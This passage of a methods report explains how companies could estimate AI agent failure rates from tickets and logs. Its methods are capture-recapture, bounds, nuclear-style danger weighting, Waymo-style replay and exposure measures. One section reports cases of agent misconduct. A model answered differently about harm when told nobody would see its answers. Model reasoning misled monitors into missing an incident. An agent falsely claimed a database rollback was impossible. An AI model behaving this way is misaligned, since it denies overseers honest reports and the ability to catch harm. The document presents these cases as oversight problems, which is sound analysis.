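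A count of rescued failures could work like that, but the partners couldn't check individual flags. They would have to accept the precision figure from a company that has an interest in the result. Letting a few trusted people see the underlying runs would be better. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a step toward this. It gives METR wide access to transcripts for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. Few companies would give such access for routine office mishaps, but an auditor who read 200 randomly chosen flags under a confidentiality agreement could check the precision figure without seeing most of the data.

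Scans can also expose workers, because a log that shows who undid an agent's mistake may also show who gave it the wrong instruction. If employees think their manager will use the results against them, some will make repairs outside the logged system, and the scan will miss them. Publishing department totals and keeping individual records from managers would probably help.

### Why an agent's own account isn't enough

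Asking the agent whether anything went wrong would take much less work than scanning its logs, but its answers may be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the four incidents, gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about possible harm. It was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

An agent's reasoning can mislead people as well. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, which made the incidents look mostly like an operational failure. In September, after closer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

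Software that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the transcripts of the incidents, and they caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A scan that uses an AI model to sort flags could likewise dismiss a real failure if the agent had written that it was deleting an unused copy.

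The commands and their results are better evidence, because the software around the agent normally records them whatever the agent writes. If a command returned "file not found" and the agent's summary says the task is complete, the mismatch is worth flagging. Records from outside the agent are better still for showing whether a loss was permanent. At SaaStr, the agent falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. A scan that relied on that claim would have recorded a permanent loss, but the platform's own history would have shown that the database was restored.

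## How can incomplete counts be turned into a failure rate?

A company that searches its tickets and logs will find only some of its agents' rescued failures. It could still estimate how often its agents fail by using the methods of epidemiologists, nuclear regulators and a driverless-car company, who have all had to work from similarly incomplete evidence. Every method needs at least one assumption that the records can't confirm.

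### Overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two lists of events.

Suppose a company ran its agents 200,000 times last year. Staff filed support tickets about 60 rescued failures. A log search found 80, after a reviewer had removed the false alarms. Twenty-four failures appear on both lists, so the company knows of 60 + 80 − 24 = 116 different ones.

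The log search found 24 of the 60 failures in the tickets, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all rescued failures, then 80 is 40% of the total, and the total is 200. The Chapman estimate is a slightly adjusted version that is more accurate for small numbers and still gives an answer when the lists don't overlap:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 81 ÷ 25) − 1 ≈ 197

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of failures on the two lists, and m is the number on both. About 81 of the 197 rescued failures would be on neither list.

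Suppose there were also 5 unrescued failures, each of which did lasting harm, and the company knows about all of them. The total is then about 202 failures in 200,000 runs, or about 1 in 1,000. The rate of lasting harm is 1 in 40,000, so using it as the failure rate would understate failures by a factor of about 40.

The usual 95% interval for the estimate of 197 is about 148 to 245, which puts the failure rate between 0.8 and 1.25 per 1,000 runs. That interval accounts only for chance, and the error could easily be larger if the method's assumptions don't hold. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which used the simpler version of the formula, lists four conditions: the sources are independent, each case can be matched correctly across them, every case has the same chance of being found, and no cases enter or leave the population during the study.

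The two lists are not independent if one feeds the other. Suppose an engineer looks up the logs for some of the tickets and adds those failures to the log list. If this adds 12 failures that the log search had missed, the log list grows to 92 and the overlap to 36, and the estimate falls from 197 to 152. If the engineer does this for every ticket, the log list grows to 116 failures and includes all 60 from the tickets. The estimate is then also 116, and the company would conclude that it had found every failure.

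Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and warn that they can seriously bias the result. The same problem affects records of deaths at work in Norway, where, for example, a doctor may record a death as work-related because the police and the labour inspectorate already know about it (*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*). The company can avoid the most obvious version of this problem by searching the logs without looking at the tickets.

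Two lists can also overlap too much even when neither feeds the other, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 300 rescued failures. Each list has a 50% chance of including each of the 100 that caused an outage, but only a 5% chance of including each of the 200 that somebody fixed quickly. Each list will hold about 60 failures, with about 25 on both, and the estimate will be about 140, less than half the true number.

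The French researchers' remedy was to compare the kinds of cases in the two sources and make separate estimates where they differed. This is hard to do for quick fixes, the failures that matter most here, because each list would hold only about 10 of the 200, probably with one or none in common. The formula would estimate a total of 60 quick fixes with one match and 120 with none.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. A reviewer may not realise that a ticket reading "client folder missing" and a deletion command logged under a different date refer to the same event. If the reviewer misses 6 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 197 to 259. It also rises if people file tickets mainly for damage they can't repair, while the log search mainly finds damage they repaired themselves. And if the tickets cover a year but the company deletes its logs after three months, most tickets can't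 be matched.

A third list, such as staff diaries, would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because an analyst can't tell from two whether they depend on each other. With three, the analyst can estimate how strongly each pair is linked, but still has to assume that the link between tickets and logs, for example, is equally strong for failures that appear in the diaries and failures that don't. Jones and colleagues found that direct referrals between sources often violate this assumption.

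The method has rarely been used for AI agents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for applying it to incomplete logs, but its studies use only synthetic data, so they can't show how well the method would work on a real company's tickets and logs.

Public incident collections are unsuitable for this method. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely mainly on news reports, so an event in one is much more likely to be in the other. A large overlap would make both look nearly complete. Removing that dependence wouldn't be enough, because an event that no journalist covers has almost no chance of entering either collection. If journalists covered 500 of 10,000 failures, even a perfect analysis of two news-based lists would give an estimate of about 500. Allmendinger and colleagues note that media coverage over-represents large, English-speaking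 companies, so the missing failures would also differ from the recorded ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* uses more kinds of source, but it rules out using its data to estimate failure rates.

If the company suspects only problems that make the estimate too low, it can treat 197 as a rough minimum. The 116 failures it has found are a firmer minimum.

### Bounds

A company that can't defend the assumption of independence can report a range instead. The economist Charles Manski developed methods for finding which values are compatible with incomplete data, before making any assumptions about the missing data. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying these methods to incident databases.

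The widest range comes from assuming nothing about the missing cases. If reviewers check a share c of all runs and find that a share p of those failed, the overall failure rate f must satisfy

c × p ≤ f ≤ c × p + (1 − c)

The overall failure rate is lowest if none of the unchecked runs failed and highest if all of them did. If reviewers check 10% of runs and 0.1% of those failed, the overall rate is between 0.01% and 90.01%. If they check 90% of runs and the same share of those failed, the range is still 0.09% to 10.09%.

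With 10% of runs checked, the upper limit of 90.01% assumes that every unchecked run failed, which is implausible. The company can narrow the range by adding an assumption. If unchecked runs fail at most five times as often as checked ones, the upper limit falls to 0.46%. Anyone who thinks five is too low can substitute a higher number. Checking a random sample of runs would be better, since the company could then estimate the failure rate in the unchecked runs without guessing.

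The invented company can make a similar calculation for its 116 known rescued failures. If at most a share u of all rescued failures is missing from its records, the total lies between 116 and 116 ÷ (1 − u). Adding the 5 unrescued failures gives these ranges:

| Largest share that could be missing | Rescued failures | All failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 116 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 116 to 155 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
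| 50% | 116 to 232 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 75% | 116 to 464 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| 90% | 116 to 1,160 | 0.6 to 5.8 |
| 99% | 116 to 11,600 | 0.6 to 58 |

The range of possible failure rates widens slowly at first and then very quickly. More runs wouldn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from how the company finds failures. If its methods find only one rescued failure in ten, collecting more runs won't improve them.

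The company can still make a decision from a wide range. Suppose it will remove an approval step only if its agents fail less than twice in every 1,000 runs. That limit allows 400 failures, and 395 of them could be rescued ones. The company is below the limit if it has found at least 30% of its rescued failures, so it only needs to judge whether it has found that share.

Evidence from other workplaces can help with that judgement. The plant operators studied by van der Schaaf and Kanse would have reported 9% of the errors they corrected. If the company's staff filed tickets at the same rate, their 60 tickets would represent 660 rescued failures, more than three times the Chapman estimate. The Chapman estimate implies that staff filed tickets for about 30% of rescued failures, which seems high unless the company makes filing very easy. The plant's figure can't replace the company's own estimate,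 but it is a good reason to check whether both lists missed the quick fixes.

Bounds can also account for doubtful classifications. *The Agent Incident Registry* found realised harm in 33% of its records in which an agent had acted, but it considered it debatable whether the agent had acted in 113 records. Reclassifying those records to make the share as low and then as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. A company could use the same method when it is unsure whether some events were failures.

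### Weighting by danger

A failure rate counts a misplaced draft and a deleted customer database equally. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a precursor programme that grades events that did no serious harm by estimating how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review committee recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse potentially serious precursors as they appeared. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, happened the next year. An inquiry into the accident called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response.

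Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC. A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports, and analysts examine the rest using a risk model of the plant concerned. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given what went wrong. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event or fault generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, though the threshold for events such as power losses can be higher at some plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page calls precursors "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000.

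Some of these events are rescues. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee mistakenly closed a valve and disabled one of a reactor's two heat-removal systems while the other was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The plant reported the mistake, but an office worker who fixed an agent's mistake in four minutes would probably tell nobody. The NRC judged the event's safety significance to be very low and didn't count it as a precursor (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

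According to Hunter, the programme identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Grading matters because a regulator who only counted precursors could see the number fall while the total risk rose.

Suppose a company grades 40 rescued failures in a similar way. For each one, a reviewer estimates the chance that it would do serious lasting harm if it happened again in the same circumstances. A deletion from a folder with tested backups might get 0.01, and a deletion of contracts that survived only on a colleague's laptop might get 0.5.

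| Rescued failures | Weight | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 in total | | 2.1 |

If all 40 failures happened again, the company should expect about two serious harms. Two of the failures account for almost half of that expected harm, so fixing their causes would do more good than preventing the 30 mildest failures.

The weights are the least reliable part of the estimate, because a reviewer in an office has little more to go on than experience and a description of what happened, whereas the NRC has detailed models of each plant's equipment. Small weights can matter as much as large ones when there are many of them. If the 30 mildest failures deserved 0.05 rather than 0.01, the total would rise from 2.1 to 3.3. Two reviewers should therefore assign weights separately and publish how far their totals differ.

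Reviewers also need to agree on whether the weights account for rescue. The NRC's models can include operators' attempts to recover from a problem, and the weights in the table similarly include the usual chance that somebody will step in. If reviewers assumed that nobody would, many of the 0.01s might become 0.5 or more, and the total would measure the danger of running the agents unsupervised. Both totals are useful, but one that mixed the two kinds of weight would be meaningless.

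Weighting known failures doesn't reveal the missing ones. If the 40 were a random sample of the invented company's 116 known rescued failures, the expected number of harms across all 116 would be about 6. Applying the same rate to the estimated 81 unknown failures assumes they were equally dangerous. The Dutch diary gives that assumption some support, since the unreported errors were potentially as serious as the reported incidents. Even the NRC's records have gaps. The plant had issued no event report for one of the ten precursors for 2024, which came from an inspection finding about a generator.

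### Replay without the rescue

A company can sometimes test what would have happened without a rescue. Waymo did this when most of its automated cars still had trained drivers behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. All but 65,000 of those miles had a driver ready to take over.

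Whenever a driver took over, Waymo gave its software the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data from just before the takeover and simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user. If so, it ran another simulation in which that person could brake or swerve, because people would have reacted to the car's different movements.

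In the simulations, fewer than 0.1% of the takeovers prevented a contact. The cars had made contact with something 20 times, and the simulations added 27 contacts that drivers had prevented. In two of the 20 real contacts, the driver had only made the contact less severe, so the researchers counted the more severe simulated version.

| | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |
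| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half of the 47. Nearly all of these contacts involved a mistake or a broken traffic rule by someone else, such as a driver running a red light, so they aren't all failures by the software.

The simulated results depend on how Waymo expected other people to behave. In one case, a driver was heading the wrong way towards the Waymo car late at night. The researchers assumed this driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't have swerved, which produced a simulated head-on collision at 29 mph. A more alert driver might have avoided it. Waymo's models gave one response to each situation, although real drivers vary, and outsiders couldn't easily check the models because they were proprietary.

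Waymo now has much better evidence of what its cars do without a driver, because its safety data hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle per million miles, compared with an estimated 1.61 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate in the earlier study was about 1.3, including simulated crashes. The difference can't show whether the simulations were accurate, because Waymo has since changed its software and expanded to other cities.

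The new data also include a simple correction for missing reports. The federal government estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. It doesn't correct the rate for airbag crashes because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

Remote staff still advise driverless cars in difficult situations. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often this happens. The public can therefore calculate how often Waymo's cars crash, but not how often they would have got into trouble without remote help. Also, not every intervention is a rescue. The report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

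A company could replay some agent runs in a similar way. It would restore a copy of the files as they were just before a person interrupted the agent, then let the same version of the agent continue in an isolated environment. Agents can act differently each time, so one replay isn't enough. If the agent deleted the database in 7 of 20 replays, the estimated chance of deletion would be 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 59%. That estimate could replace a reviewer's guess about what would have happened without the interruption.

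Waymo used the software version that had been on the road at the time, because later versions had benefited from the lessons of those takeovers. Agent companies would need to keep old versions for the same reason. The agent might also notice that it was running in a copy and behave differently. Replay works much better for a command that somebody stopped than for damage that somebody repaired. No simulation could reliably predict how PocketOS's customers would have coped if Railway had never found the backup.

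### Measuring exposure

A failure rate also needs a suitable denominator. The invented company had about 202 failures in 200,000 runs. If it had 404 failures in 600,000 runs the next year, the number of failures would have doubled, but the failure rate would have fallen by a third, from about 1.0 to 0.7 per 1,000 runs.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these changes. They start with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For agents, the question might be: among customer databases that an agent had permission to change, how many did an agent delete per year? An analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares them:

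change in harm per exposure = (H2 ÷ H1) ÷ (E2 ÷ E1)

H1 and H2 are the harm in the two periods, and E1 and E2 are the exposure, meaning opportunities for the harm to occur. When exposure rises, Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "escalating" if harm per exposure also rises and "mitigating" if it falls, even if total harm has grown.

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of failures therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled, so the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

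This result depends heavily on one company's figures. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying total conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests of its own models, and they applied that share to every chatbot. Dividing harmful conversations by total conversations therefore gives the same share, which was 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. If OpenAI's tests were too favourable to its newer models, the improvement would be smaller than it looks.

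They allow each harm estimate to be off by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, they give a 59% chance that the trend is mitigating, 10% that it is escalating and 32% that it is too uncertain to classify. They also recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Under that rule, a company that could have missed more than 99% of its rescued failures would give no estimate.

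Trends can be easier to estimate than levels. If a company finds 30% of its rescued failures every year, its count will always be too low, but the percentage change from one year to the next will be right. If the share it finds changes, the percentage change will be wrong too.

Runs aren't always the best measure of exposure. If only 20,000 of the invented company's 200,000 runs had permission to delete data or send messages, and all 202 failures happened in those, the failure rate among them is about 1 in 100. A company could make its rate look ten times lower by including the 180,000 runs that could do little damage. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to fail, so a rising rate per run may only mean that people are giving agents bigger tasks. A company should report how many runs could have done damage and how long a typical one lasts.

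### Figures a company could publish

A company that uses agents could publish a useful summary without releasing its logs. For the invented company, it might look like this:

| Figure | Entry for the year |
|---|---|
| Runs | 200,000, of which 20,000 could delete data or send messages |
| Failures | 121 known, about 202 estimated |
| Rescues by type | 116 known: 50 before the action took effect and 66 afterwards; 70 of the 116 were informal |
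| Unrescued harms | 5 |
| Rescue hours | 174 for the known rescues |
| Uncertainty | 153 to 250 failures from chance alone; probably more if both lists missed quick fixes |

These figures give a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, a lasting-harm rate of 1 in 40,000 and a rescue rate of about 98%. The company should report known and estimated failures separately, so that a reader who distrusts the estimate can still use the 121 known failures as a minimum. It should also explain how it searched for failures, so that readers can tell whether the figures for two years are comparable.

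The types of rescue show what the company depends on. If it reduced staff, it could lose informal rescues like the 70 counted here. The 66 late rescues include any losses that were later recovered, which did temporary harm that the 5 unrescued cases leave out. A company with enough detail could add the danger weights, so that readers could tell whether its failures were mostly trivial.

The 174 hours average out to about an hour and a half per known rescue. Multiplying that average by the estimated 197 rescues gives almost 300 hours, but this is probably too high because unrecorded rescues were likely quicker.

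Small companies may have too few failures for a reliable estimate. Suppose a company has 3 failures reported in tickets and finds 4 in a log search, with none appearing in both. The Chapman estimate would be 19 failures in total, but it would drop to 9 if just one failure appeared in both. Such a company would do better to publish its number of runs, the 7 failures it knows about and the hours it spent on them, and leave the estimated total blank.
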